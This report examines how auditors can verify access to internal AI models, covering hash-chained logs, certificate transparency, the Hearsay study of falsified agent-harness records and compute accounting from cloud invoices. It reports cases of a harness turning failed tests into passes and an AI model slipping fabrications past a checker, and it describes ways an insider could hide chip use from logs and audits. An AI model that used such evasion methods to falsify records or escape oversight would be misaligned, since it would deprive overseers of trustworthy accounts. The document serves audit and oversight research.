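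The coverage result builds on the lemma. Suppose that in every world someone could add a violation without changing any of the independent records the rule uses. Then a sound rule never returns "supported". If the claim is false, "supported" is wrong. If the claim is true, suppose someone adds one violation and the audited company leaves it out of its own records. The independent records are the same by assumption, and the company's records are the same because of the omission, but the claim is now false. By the lemma, the verdict in the original world, where the claim is true, must also be "undecidable".

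The result applies to all the independent records taken together, so collecting more of them does not necessarily help. Once an employee has signed in, one more unapproved prompt changes nothing in Microsoft's sign-in records, however accurate they are, or in AWS's logs or any customer's files. An auditor could obtain all of these and still be unable to return "supported".

Zhao also shows that signatures and hash chains (logs in which each entry carries a fingerprint of the one before) cannot reveal an omitted action, because the omission leaves the signed entries unchanged. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view from auditing standards in *Law at the Speed of AI*. They treat an AI system's records as information produced by the company under audit, and argue that ensuring the records are complete requires every external action to pass through a checkpoint that records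 it before carrying it out. They propose such a system themselves, but their argument does not depend on their particular design.

### Three emails in the log, four at the gateway

Zhao works through an invented case in which a firm's AI agent emails documents to outsiders. The firm claims that throughout March, whenever the agent emailed an attachment to an outsider, it followed policy P-7. Under that policy, a signed-in person has to approve both the recipient and the attachment beforehand. The case involves three records: the agent's own log, an authorization server's log of approvals, and the log of a mail gateway that every outgoing email has to pass through.

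The agent's settings include an approval step and allow it to email any address. They don't show what it sent in March, so they can't settle the claim on their own. For one email, the server logged an approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway delivered the email four seconds later to the same recipient with a matching attachment. That email met the policy, but the claim covers all of March.

Another email went to a press address. The agent's chat window had logged a confirmation under a user's account, but the server's log, which was complete for the period, contained no approval. A click in the agent's own interface does not count as an approval under P-7, so this one email contradicts the claim for the whole month. In another case, the firm had lost an hour of the server's log while moving its storage. Someone may have approved that hour's email, but the record is missing, so no verdict on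 that email is possible.

The last part of the case is the most useful for access audits. The agent's log is signed, hash-chained and passes every check, but it lists three emails, while the gateway shows four from the agent's account. Perhaps the agent sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log dropped an entry, or a person used the same account. No approval matches the fourth email, but the verdict on it is still undecidable because nothing establishes that the agent sent it. Zhao's remedy is to have the gateway record which program sent each message.

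So a second record can reveal that something is missing without showing who was responsible. Likewise, if an outside party could show that the chips were busy during the missing week with no matching log entry, the auditor would have a reason to ask about the gap but still wouldn't know who had used the model.

### Refuting a claim is easier than supporting it

In the paper, one well-evidenced violation is enough to refute a claim of proper use, but supporting the claim requires evidence that covers every use. The press email is such a violation because the gateway is accurate and the approvals log is complete, so every world that fits the records contains the email and none contains an approval for it. If an access log shows two million approved uses and no unapproved ones, the claim is still undecidable until something rules out a use that the log missed.

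Coverage is also necessary but not sufficient. Zhao notes that even when every entry in the agent's log matches one at the gateway, and vice versa, an action might have bypassed both.

Refuting a claim could also be difficult at an AI company. The press email is a violation because the agent and the team running it cannot change the approvals log. But the company itself runs a system like AccessManager, so a senior insider might be able to have an approval added afterwards.

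Zhao's independent writers are other teams in the same firm. The IT department exports the gateway log, and the identity team exports the approvals. Relying on them is reasonable when the suspect is an agent or the people operating it. But if the suspect could be the chief executive, who can give orders to both teams, the audited party is effectively the whole company. Neither log is then independent, and the same is true of almost every other record that account 417's request left behind.

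The other assumptions can also fail. Outside witnesses can be wrong, as the confirmations in the name of Wirecard's trustee showed. In the model, an approval from a signed-in account counts as the account holder's own, although people share accounts. The audited party is also assumed never to invent entries, but an insider might log a fictitious test to explain a week of heavy chip use. If the model allowed for invented entries, the auditor would have more possible histories to rule out, and "supported" would be harder to reach.

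Real audits require reasonable confidence rather than certainty, so a practising auditor might object that this standard is too strict. Zhao also leaves out sampling and materiality (how large an error must be to matter), and has not tested the method on a real system. But identical records are a problem even when the auditor needs only reasonable confidence. By Bayes' rule, evidence should change a belief only if it is more likely under one explanation than under another. If the log would look the same with or without hidden use, an auditor who started with a 10 percent suspicion should still have a 10 percent suspicion after reading it. Interviews or tests of the company's controls might change that figure, though less so if the suspect is a senior insider.

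An email to an outsider also leaves a copy with the recipient, an advantage of the email case that Zhao does not need to use. A prompt to an internal model has no outside recipient. It still needs time on a chip, whether or not anyone logs it, and that may be the hardest trace for an insider to avoid. If someone other than the company keeps a record of chip use, that record could differ between world A and world B, at least for something as large as the missing week.

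## Do tamper-evident logs remove the need for an outside witness?

A company that wants outsiders to trust its access log can seal it, so that a later edit leaves a visible break. Sealing is cheap and works well against changes to existing entries, but Zhao proved that it cannot reveal a use that was never logged. An auditor still needs to know which deceptions sealing does make harder.

### Three entries and their fingerprints

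The basic tool is a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint. A common one, SHA-256, produces 32 bytes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same fingerprint. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint also covers the fingerprint before it. In slightly simplified form, the formula that Shaw (2026) gives in *No Decision Without a Record* is

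hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ),

where eᵢ is the i-th entry, hᵢ is its fingerprint and ‖ means joining the two end to end. The chain begins from a fixed value, h₀.

A toy version that can be checked by hand replaces SHA-256 with simple arithmetic. It starts from 0, and for each entry it multiplies the previous fingerprint by 3, adds the account number and keeps the last three digits. In this example, accounts 417, 205 and 388 use the helpful-only model in that order, and someone later changes 417 to 112 in the log.

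| Entry | Original fingerprint | Recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1: account 417 (edited to 112) | 417 | 112 |
| 2: account 205 | 3 × 417 + 205 = 1,456, so 456 | 3 × 112 + 205 = 541 |
| 3: account 388 | 3 × 456 + 388 = 1,756, so 756 | 3 × 541 + 388 = 2,011, so 011 |

If the insider edits the first entry but leaves the old fingerprints in place, an auditor who recomputes them gets 112 where the log has 417. A more careful insider replaces all three fingerprints with a consistent new chain (112, 541, 011), and nothing in the log shows the replacement. A digital signature on each fingerprint helps only if the insider cannot use the signing key, which the company normally holds.

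The company can fix this by giving an outsider the latest fingerprint, called a checkpoint, before anyone has a reason to change the log. If the outsider has held 756 since Tuesday and the company's chain has 011 in the same place on Wednesday, the chain is a forgery. The checkpoint doesn't disclose the entries, and a year of hourly SHA-256 checkpoints would take up about 280 kilobytes. The auditor has to get the checkpoints directly from the outsider, for the same reason that Peregrine's auditors needed the bank's real address.

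Large logs use a tree of fingerprints instead of a simple chain. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach describe an untrusted log keeper who must prove to auditors that individual entries are still there and that today's log is consistent with what the auditors saw before. With a tree, proving that one entry is in a log of a million takes only about 20 fingerprints.

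Suppose account 291 also used the model, between 205 and 388, but bypassed the gateway. The log has no entry for this use, so the chain is still 417, 456, 756. It still matches the checkpoint held by the outsider, who can vouch only for what the company submitted.

### Losing the end of the chain

A chain can also lose its newest entries. If the third entry disappears, the remaining two (417, 456) still form a valid chain. Someone who holds the checkpoint 756 would notice, but nobody would notice the loss of entries added after that checkpoint and removed before the next one.

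Shaw measured how this can happen by accident. The system in the study decides whether an AI agent may use a tool, and it writes each decision to a hash chain before it answers. If it cannot write the entry, it gives no decision. Shaw crashed, froze and overfilled parts of the system in 70 runs with 155,946 requests, while a separate checker kept its own list of the answers it received. Every decision the system returned was in the chain. In a control experiment, Shaw let the database report entries as saved before they reached the disk. Crashes then wiped out 7 decisions over five runs. Every chain still verified, but the checker found the losses because it had its own list.

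An AI company could apply the same rule to its gateway, so that the model answers only after the log entry is saved to disk. That would prevent many accidental gaps. In Shaw's tests, all on one laptop, writing the entry took about 45 percent of the server's time per decision at low load. The share would presumably be much smaller for a large model, since producing an answer takes far more computing than checking a permission. But the rule has no effect on requests that don't pass through the gateway.

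### Certificate transparency

The best-known working system of this kind protects the web. When a browser connects to google.com, the site presents a certificate, a signed statement that a particular encryption key belongs to google.com. Any of hundreds of companies, called certificate authorities, can sign such a statement for any site. A dishonest or hacked authority can therefore help an attacker impersonate Google.

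In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued at least 531 false certificates. DigiNotar found and cancelled several batches and believed it had contained the intrusion. Then Google's Chrome browser warned a user in Iran about a certificate for google.com. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach "Operation Black Tulip"* (Prins, 2011), the interim report by the security firm Fox-IT, notes that the certificate's serial number did not appear in DigiNotar's records. Nobody could tell how many other false certificates were also missing from those records.

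DigiNotar generally kept its logs on the servers that the hackers had taken over, and Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012), in *Black Tulip*, found evidence of tampering. They concluded that a lack of suspicious entries could not rule out unauthorised activity, so they examined traffic from outside the company instead. Browsers routinely check with the issuing authority whether a certificate is still valid. Each request includes the certificate's serial number, so a request with a number missing from DigiNotar's records may point to an unrecorded certificate. For the google.com certificate, validity requests had come from about 300,000 internet addresses, some 95 percent of them in Iran.

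This is the closest real case to the missing week. The event had no log entry, and it was discovered because of what happened on other people's machines. The hackers could not avoid that exposure, because a false certificate is useless until they show it to a victim's browser.

The DigiNotar hack led to certificate transparency, in which authorities submit the certificates they issue to public, append-only logs. Treitz (2026) explains the procedure in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*. The log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a set time, typically up to 24 hours. The main browsers reject certificates without timestamps from at least two logs. Anyone can download the logs, and site owners or firms working for them look for certificates the owner never requested.

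Outside checks of this kind have found problems that a company's own audit missed. In 2015 the certificate authority Symantec reviewed its records and disclosed 23 test certificates that it had issued without the site owners' knowledge. Sleevi (2015), writing for Google in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, reports that Google found several more questionable certificates using the public logs and "a few minutes of work". Symantec looked again and found another 164 certificates for existing domains and 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered.

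Public logs also need someone to read them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, an address that belongs to the internet company Cloudflare, without Cloudflare's permission. Cloudflare runs a public log and sells a service that watches for such certificates, yet it learned of these from outsiders in September 2025. Cloudflare admits in *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) that it "failed three times" to monitor its own addresses properly, and it calls the detection lucky. Browsers require certificates to be logged, but most of the software that uses 1.1.1.1 to look up web addresses does not, so Fina's certificates would have worked there without ever appearing in a log.

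### Why the precedent fits poorly

Certificate transparency relies mostly on browsers to keep its logs complete. A certificate authority can leave a certificate out of the logs, but the main browsers will then reject it. Internal AI models normally have no equivalent check outside the company, so a model can answer a request whether or not anyone logs it.

Outsiders also need to know what to look for. Treitz notes that whether a certificate is false depends on what the site's owner knows. Google knows which certificates it ordered, so it can spot an extra one. If an AI company published its entire access log, nobody outside would have a list of internal queries to compare it with. Publishing the log would also expose trade secrets contained in prompts, whereas certificates are already public.

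Part of the idea carries over, since employees could check the entries under their own names, much as site owners check certificates. The holder of account 417 might notice a request that someone else made with that account. This would be a decent test of occurrence, but it may not catch missing queries, because the insider who sent one may be the only person who knows about it.

The operator of a certificate log can also be dishonest, signing a timestamp for a certificate but never adding the certificate to the log. To catch this, Chrome sends Google some of the timestamps its users receive, with their consent, and Google checks that the certificates were added. Treitz shows that ordinary certificate transparency depends on an honest log operator and that this extra check can remove that dependence. The check works because the signed timestamp is a receipt, and it goes to a web user who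 has good reason to want the log complete. A receipt would not help expose a hidden query, because it would go to the person hiding the query.

### The Hearsay study

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether anyone can check a record that has only one writer. The study looked at AI agents that write code. A program called a harness runs such an agent. It passes messages between the model and the computer, carries out the model's commands, and also writes the record of what happened. The harness is in much the same position as a company's gateway.

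The researchers first examined sixteen agent frameworks, the software developers use to build or run agents. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Thirteen had no append-only log, and the other three had one that the framework itself wrote. An AI model made these judgements by reading the source code, and a second model from another vendor also found no framework with a record that outsiders could check independently.

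They then added a hash chain to one harness, aider, and made aider falsify its record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified on all 28 runs because nobody had changed the records after aider wrote them.

The team also tested whether a careful reader could spot a false record. They made an altered copy of each of 115 genuine records by removing, changing or adding one item, and used only alterations that a strong AI model could not pick out by comparing the two versions. Three AI models and a panel of people then judged the records one at a time. The best reader, Claude Sonnet 5, flagged 49 percent of the altered records and 5 percent of the clean ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85 percent of the altered records, but also 42 percent of the clean ones. The human panel flagged 37 percent of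 the altered records and 10 percent of the clean ones. A newer model might do better when an alteration leaves an inconsistency in the record, but a better reader would not help when it leaves none.

A second record did much better. The researchers ran the agents in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and kept a ledger outside the harness. It recorded every message to and from the model, every program that started and every file that changed. A simple program then checked the first record against the ledger for omissions, inventions and changes.

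In the strictest test, the researchers fixed all the rules before collecting the data. The comparison caught 64 of 66 altered records and raised no false alarms on 84 clean ones. In an earlier test, on records that nobody had written rules for before, it caught 109 of 115 altered records. The false-alarm rate in that test is less certain, because the comparison flagged 37 of the 115 clean records when it used only the exceptions the researchers had named in advance. This fell to 1 only after they read the records and added more exceptions.

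The ledger also exposed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one command per turn. When the model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This or a similar gap affected 19 of its 28 runs in the final set, although the saved records looked complete.

Some attempts to cheat the ledger partly worked. In 14 runs, the researchers used a harness that changed any failed test results to passes before the model saw them, so the ledger's copy of the messages also contained the false results. The ledger's separate record of running programs still exposed them in all 11 runs that had a failure to hide. In another trial, an AI model that knew the rules got 35 fabrications past the comparison by repeating genuine sentences, until the team changed one line of the program.

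The study covers five harnesses and fourteen short coding tasks in a sandbox, so it applies to company access logs only by analogy. The analogy is good on the main point, since a gateway's log also has one writer and a seal on it would verify even if the log were inaccurate. It is weaker on how easy it would be to get a second record. The researchers could force all of an agent's traffic through their ledger, but a senior insider at an AI company may be able to start another copy of the model elsewhere.

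They also assumed that whoever ran the sandbox was honest, and they could test this assumption. The final set of runs used an OpenAI model, and OpenAI's own copies of all 708 calls to it matched the ledger byte for byte. But if OpenAI's staff use an internal OpenAI model, the company that stores those copies is also the company under audit.

### Grades of evidence

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades records by who could have falsified them without detection. The scale is for audits of AI agents, but it also suits access logs well.

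| Grade | Kind of record | Falsification it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own account | None |
| 1 | Logs that the provider controls | Edits by the agent |
| 2 | Signed logs with checkpoints that an outsider has witnessed | Also later rewriting by the operator or provider |
| 3 | Records made inside attested hardware, which signs a statement about the software it is running | Also entries that the provider invents before sealing them |

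An audit gets the grade of the weakest record its conclusion depends on. An ordinary access log is grade 1. It is fair evidence about an AI agent or a junior employee, but poor evidence about the people who run the logging. Outside checkpoints would raise it to grade 2. Even grade 3 fails if someone compromises the hardware that signs the statements.

The grades do not measure how complete a record is. Ghanem and Al-Bander give the example of a service that took fingerprints of web pages but stopped reading each page at 8,388,608 bytes. For 74 addresses it had read exactly that many, so it may have seen only the beginning of the page. A fingerprint of the beginning is correct and could have every signature and attestation that grade 3 requires, but it is not evidence about the rest of the page.

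They therefore want every important record to carry a declaration stating whether the observation finished, what it was meant to cover, and what it left out and why. Without one, an auditor may draw conclusions only about the part that the record shows. This sensible rule would stop a company from presenting a log of customer traffic as a log of all use. But someone has to write the declaration, and that person may be mistaken or lying. While logging was off on Anthropic's contractor platforms, a company that had not noticed the gap would have declared its log complete in good faith, and an insider hiding a week of use would have declared the same thing.

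### What seals are good for

*Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (2026) describes a scheme for sealing logs, by the cryptographers Schneier and Kelsey, that protects the entries a machine wrote before an attacker took it over. With a similar scheme, DigiNotar's investigators could have relied on the older parts of the logs even though the hackers controlled the servers.

In the case of the missing week, the insider therefore has to plan ahead. If the company lodges a checkpoint every hour, an entry that has been in the log for more than an hour cannot be removed without causing a mismatch, so the insider has to keep the run out of the log from the start. People probably often decide to cover something up only after it goes wrong, and by then it will be too late.

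Checkpoints also establish when entries were added, which helps auditors catch backdated approvals. Suppose account 417 used the helpful-only model on Tuesday without approval, and on Friday someone adds an approval dated Monday. If an outsider holds hourly checkpoints of the approval log, the company cannot show that the entry was in the log on Monday, and the auditor can treat it as backdated. This makes violations much easier to prove if they appear in the access log. The outsider could be an automated service. Dai and colleagues, for example, used a public timestamping service to date the latest line of their ledger.

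Finally, a seal raises the number of people needed for a deception. One administrator may be able to delete an entry from an ordinary log. With outside checkpoints, the insider needs help from either the outsider or engineers who can prevent the use from being logged, and those engineers may leave traces in the gateway's change records. For illustration, if each person the insider approaches independently has a 30 percent chance of refusing, a scheme that needs one helper succeeds 70 percent of the time, and one that needs four succeeds 0.7⁴ ≈ 24 percent of the time.

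That calculation assumes the four engineers decide independently. Engineers who all report to the same chief executive may well make the same choice, so adding a fifth could do less to prevent a cover-up than giving the checkpoints to someone outside the company.

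## What could a cloud provider's records and invoices confirm?

Many AI companies run their models on rented chips. The cloud provider, also called a compute provider, has to bill for the chips and keep them running, so it has its own records about them. The insider in the missing week needed 1,000 chips for seven days. If the AI company rented those chips, an auditor can write to the provider, much as a financial auditor writes to a bank.

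### What the provider can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gave the first full account of these records, based on providers' privacy policies and six interviews with large and small providers. The table groups the data in the same way and adds what each kind might show about the missing week. A cluster is a group of linked machines that can work on one job.

| Kind of data | Examples | Does the provider have it? | What it might show about the missing week |
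|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, network addresses, times of access | Yes | Which company rented the chips |
| Billing data | Types of chip, number of machines, hours rented | Yes | That the company had the chips that week |
| Cluster data | Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes | That part of the cluster was busy |
| Machine data | How hard each chip and its memory were working | Some providers do | Which chips were busy, and when |
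| Workload data | Code, models, prompts, answers | Normally not | Which model ran, and what for |

Some of this data is easier to falsify than the rest. Customers can give false names and addresses, and they can disguise their work in the cluster and machine data, though this would probably slow it down. Heim and colleagues consider billing data very hard or impossible for a customer to alter, because the provider meters the usage.

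They were mainly interested in rules for large training runs, where a regulator needs to know how much computing a customer did and roughly what kind. An access auditor needs to know which employee sent a request, to which model, and what it contained. Providers do not normally look at customers' code or data without permission, unless the law compels them or they need to do so to keep the cluster working. Amazon's customer is Anthropic, and Amazon would not normally recognize an Anthropic employee's account, such as account 417 in the earlier example.

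Providers also meter the data entering and leaving a cluster, which might help detect the theft of model weights. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up about a terabyte, and the meter would register a transfer of that size. But if a company moves thousands of terabytes a month, both it and its auditor could easily overlook the transfer.

Cloud providers also log administrative actions on a customer's account, such as starting machines, adding users or changing permissions. If the insider rented the 1,000 chips through the provider's ordinary controls, this log would show which login was used. AWS's version, CloudTrail, keeps the last 90 days of such actions by default, and customers cannot switch off Google Cloud's equivalent. More detailed logs, such as records of who opened a stored file, are mostly optional, so an administrator at the AI company can leave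 them off. Changing that setting normally leaves an entry in the administrative log, which an auditor could look for.

However, a large AI company may rarely use those controls, because it can rent a big block of machines, keep them running and assign jobs with its own software. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic spent years building a "proprietary orchestration layer" that decides which jobs run on which chips across its providers. If that software starts a job on a machine that is already running, the provider's administrative log presumably has no entry for it. The record of which jobs ran on which chips then belongs to the AI company, as the access log does.

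In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates twenty ways of overseeing AI chips on a scale from "speculative" to "currently deployable", and puts providers' billing records and technical data in the "currently deployable" category. Ansari says their main weakness is that they are incomplete. Each provider has data only on its own machines, nobody adds up the totals across providers, and data centres that AI companies own are not covered. Ansari adds that reporting by providers has never been tested against someone trying to defeat it.

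### Who rents from whom

Anthropic's arrangements are the best documented, because the company filed a *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October to sell shares to the public. According to Forlini, Anthropic rents computing power from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) adds two smaller providers, Nscale and Lambda. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that by November the company had $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing.

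An auditor of Anthropic would therefore have at least six providers to write to. This makes collusion harder, because an insider would need help from several companies to falsify all the records. But no single reply would cover everything, so missing one provider would leave a gap, like the twenty-first bank account.

Google owns its data centres, so if an auditor of its AI models asked Google Cloud how the chips had been used, the answer would come from the company being audited. Meta also supplies its own computing power, and SpaceX owns the Nvidia chips that it rents to Anthropic. OpenAI relied mainly on Microsoft when Heim and colleagues wrote, and has since signed contracts with other providers, including Oracle and Amazon.

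Heim and colleagues argue that an AI company should not escape oversight by classifying its computing as internal. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) had suggested that large technology companies might have to keep the same records on their own use as on a customer's, but left the details for later research. Such records would be useful to a regulator, but for an access audit they would have the same weakness as the access log, since the company would write both.

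Anthropic is moving in this direction. Forlini reports that under a plan called Anthropic Direct, the company will lease data centres that partners build and manage, with rent of $125.2 billion over five years. The partners find the land and power and run the sites, so an auditor would still have someone outside Anthropic to ask. But a partner that looks after power and cooling may know much less about individual chips than Amazon does.

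### Landlord, shareholder, lender and rival

A bank that confirms a balance usually has no stake in the customer beyond the account and perhaps a loan. Anthropic's cloud providers have more ties to it. Amazon has invested $18 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic's agreements cap Amazon's stake at 12 percent and Google's at 14.99 percent, although each investor can waive its cap. Zinner also reports that Amazon holds $6.2 billion of loans to Anthropic. Microsoft is a shareholder too. All three buy Anthropic's models and compete with it.

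Heim and colleagues warn that close partners have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, because both profit when AI development moves fast. The warning is most convincing when the whole company wants to hide something, such as a training run that breaks a rule. In the missing week, the culprit is one senior insider, and a shareholder might well want to know what that person was doing. But a shareholder might also prefer to deal with the matter quietly, particularly shortly before a share sale.

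Control is less of a concern. According to Anthropic's filing, its strategic partners are the main holders of a class of shares with almost no votes. Anthropic also does not own or run Amazon.

How much an AI company could pressure its cloud provider depends on their contract. PCAOB staff warned that a confirming party may give in to a customer that brings in much of its business. Sean (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic's minimum commitment of $110 billion equals about 19 percent of the orders that AWS has signed but not yet delivered, a large share for one customer. But Anthropic cannot cancel the contract, which runs to 2036, unless Amazon seriously breaks it, so a threat to take its business elsewhere would have little effect.

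SpaceX looks more exposed to pressure from Anthropic, which is its largest customer according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Anthropic's payments should reach about $3.1 billion a month, and from early 2027 either side can end the agreements on 90 days' notice. SpaceX might therefore find it hard to ignore a request from Anthropic to interpret an auditor's question narrowly.

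A cloud provider does well on the other tests for a confirming party, as long as the questions are about chips. It meters the chips itself and makes the records before any auditor asks. An auditor can also find Amazon or Google without the AI company's help, so the post office box trick that fooled Peregrine's auditors would be hard to repeat.

Providers are worse at noticing omissions. A provider that collects machine data would have a record of the missing week even if the access log did not. But it never sees the access log, and it has no reason to object when a paying customer's chips are busy, so the auditor would have to compare the two records.

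### The bill for an idle chip

Cloud providers sell computing in two main ways. With on-demand rental, the customer pays for machines by the second or hour as it uses them. With reserved rental, the customer books machines for days, months or longer and pays whether or not it uses them.

Take a company that reserves 100,000 chips for 30 days at an invented price of $3 per chip-hour. The bill is

100,000 chips × 720 hours × $3 = $216 million.

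The bill doesn't depend on how the chips were used. It is $216 million whether 1,000 of them stood idle for a week or an insider used them during that time. If the insider had instead rented 1,000 extra chips on demand for the week at the same price, the invoice would have been $504,000 higher, and someone in the finance department might have asked why.

Frontier companies have committed to pay for large amounts of computing whether or not they use it. According to Sean, Anthropic's amended filing of November 2 sets minimum payments of about $121 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $45 billion to Microsoft. According to the original filing, which Zinner quotes, the company owes such minimums "regardless of actual usage".

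The Google and Amazon contracts include a true-up, a payment that brings the customer's bill up to a minimum, so extra use may not change the amount due even where the provider meters it. Suppose a contract has a minimum of $100 million a month and the metered use comes to $90 million. The customer pays a true-up of $10 million. If an insider's run adds $504,000 of metered use, the true-up falls to $9,496,000 and the total is still $100 million. An auditor should therefore ask the provider for the metered use behind the invoice as well as the amount due.

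The missing queries don't show up on either kind of bill, because they require no additional chips. Even if each of 200 queries had eight chips to itself for 30 seconds, a generous estimate, they would take about 13 chip-hours, or roughly one part in five million of the month's 72 million.

### Compute accounting

Since the bill shows only what the company could have used, an auditor has to find out what it did with the chips. Compute accounting means matching all the chip-hours a company had against the work it declares:

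unexplained chip-hours = available − declared work − idle and repair time.

Heim and colleagues use the term for estimating how much computing a customer did, and they describe two ways to do it. The theoretical estimate multiplies the capacity of the rented machines by the hours the customer had them, which requires only billing data. The empirical estimate uses measurements such as how busy each chip was. The theoretical estimate is easier to get, but it is an upper limit because it counts idle chips as available for secret work.

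Proposals for verifying arms-control-style treaties on AI use this to test for hidden work. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that a data centre keep a register of what its chips did, let inspectors verify it, and then show that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains the appeal of this approach. If an inspector knows the total chip-hours and the company says its chips were almost always busy, the company must disclose every job to account for them all, because omitting one would leave a gap.

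This is just the kind of evidence that an access log lacks, because it starts from a total that someone else can confirm. How well it works depends on the size of the gap compared with the errors. With 100,000 chips over 30 days:

- The company had 72,000,000 chip-hours.
- An error of 1 percent is 720,000 chip-hours.
- The missing week took 168,000 chip-hours, or 0.23 percent.

So a 1 percent error would be more than four times the size of the missing week. Errors that large could easily arise, because machines fail, jobs crash and restart, and chips wait for data or for other chips to finish. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 percent, and the auditor investigates whenever the unexplained amount is more than two standard deviations above zero. The auditor would then investigate 2.3 percent of months with no hidden use and 3.9 percent of months with the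 missing week, and so would miss the hidden use about 96 percent of the time.

The auditor can do much better by comparing smaller amounts. The figures below assume that all 1,000 chips are in one building, which has 10,000 chips.

| What the auditor compares | Chip-hours available | Share taken by the missing week |
|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 chips for 30 days | 72,000,000 | 0.23% |
| All 100,000 chips for that week | 16,800,000 | 1% |
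| One building of 10,000 chips for that week | 1,680,000 | 10% |
| The 1,000 chips themselves for that week | 168,000 | 100% |

The missing week would be obvious in data on individual machines, because 1,000 chips that the company had declared idle would have been working for seven days. But this check needs both machine data, which only some providers collect, and the company's declaration of what each machine was doing, neither of which can be obtained from invoices alone.

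An insider who knew about the comparison could, for example, spread the hidden job across all 100,000 chips. Running it 1 percent of the time would take about 14 minutes a day on each chip, which might look like ordinary waste. But this would be clumsy, because a model has to load before it can do anything and the hidden job would keep interrupting other people's jobs.

Padding is probably easier. If a genuine training run took 10 million chip-hours, the company could hide the missing week by declaring 10,168,000. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors rerun parts of the declared work to check whether it takes as long as the company says. The reruns would take place in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets, which they admit is "a tall order". This would be easier to arrange between a company and its auditor than between the United States and China, but still expensive.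 A rerun would also have to be accurate to within 1.7 percent to expose this amount of padding.

The easiest way to hide chip use is to report it as idle time. If the company says that a tenth of its chips were idle and nobody checks, 7.2 million chip-hours go unexamined, enough for 43 missing weeks. An auditor who has only invoices must rely on the company's figure for idle time, which the insider may be senior enough to influence.

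### What invoices can establish

Invoices are still useful because any accounting of chips must start with a reliable total. The auditor can ask each provider what types of chip the company had, how many, where and for which dates, and compare the answers with the company's own list. The auditor should count each type separately, because Anthropic uses chips designed by Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and one type may do as much computation in an hour as another does in several. Egan and Heim note that providers already bill in chip-hours and can convert these into total calculations, which would put different chips on a common scale.

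Cape Fear Advisors' comparison of SpaceX's and Anthropic's filings shows how such a check might work. In June, SpaceX described a deal worth $1.25 billion a month, which either side could give notice to end from about August. In October, Anthropic described a deal worth about $3.1 billion a month, which neither side could give notice to end before January 2027. The companies had changed the terms between the two filings. An auditor who found the same mismatch would treat it as a confirmation exception and ask for the amended contract.

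To find out which providers to ask, an auditor would need to search the company's debts and leases, as well as its payments, for anything that resembles computing. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an agreement under which Anthropic can cover up to $42 billion of rent for chip equipment by giving the chip designer Broadcom notes, a form of debt, instead of money. An auditor who looked only at bank transfers could miss all the chips that Anthropic rents this way.

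If a company owns its data centres, the nearest equivalent is the invoice from its chip supplier. That could confirm how many chips the company bought, but not whether they still work or what they are used for. Ansari discusses a registry that would track each advanced chip from the factory to its destruction, and considers it feasible in the near term.

A reliable total is most useful for detecting large secret training runs. Heim and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a run of 10²⁶ calculations, then the US threshold for reporting to the government, would take around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days. That is about 130 million chip-hours, or 43 million a month. For a company with 100,000 such chips, the monthly figure is sixty times the 1 percent error in the example and six times the idle time if the chips are unused a tenth of the time, so no plausible error could conceal the run.

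The limit applies only if the auditor has found all the chips. Heim and colleagues compare splitting a job among providers to "structuring", in which criminals break a payment into smaller ones so that their bank does not report it. Each provider would see a medium-sized customer, and someone would have to add up the providers' totals to see the whole run.

Some providers may also be able to tell the auditor roughly what kind of work the chips did. Researchers such as Kimpson, Baker and Graham (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026) are trying to detect training from electrical signals alone.

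### Accounts the company did not mention

A cloud provider can reveal an account missing from the company's list if the auditor asks for all of the company's accounts, not just the listed ones. The request should cover subsidiaries and purchases through resellers. It will work best if the provider has verified its customers' identities.

Know-your-customer rules require banks to verify who their customers are. Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 that the US government impose similar rules on compute providers, partly because Chinese organisations could rent chips over the internet that US export controls stopped them from buying. Providers would verify the identity of any customer whose computing passed a set threshold, keep records, and report customers who matched a high-risk profile. An executive order introduced some of this for foreign customers in October 2023, but Ansari notes that a new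 order revoked it in January 2025. Ansari rates such rules as feasible in the near term and says the main difficulty is coordination, because a customer can split its use among several providers or move to another country.

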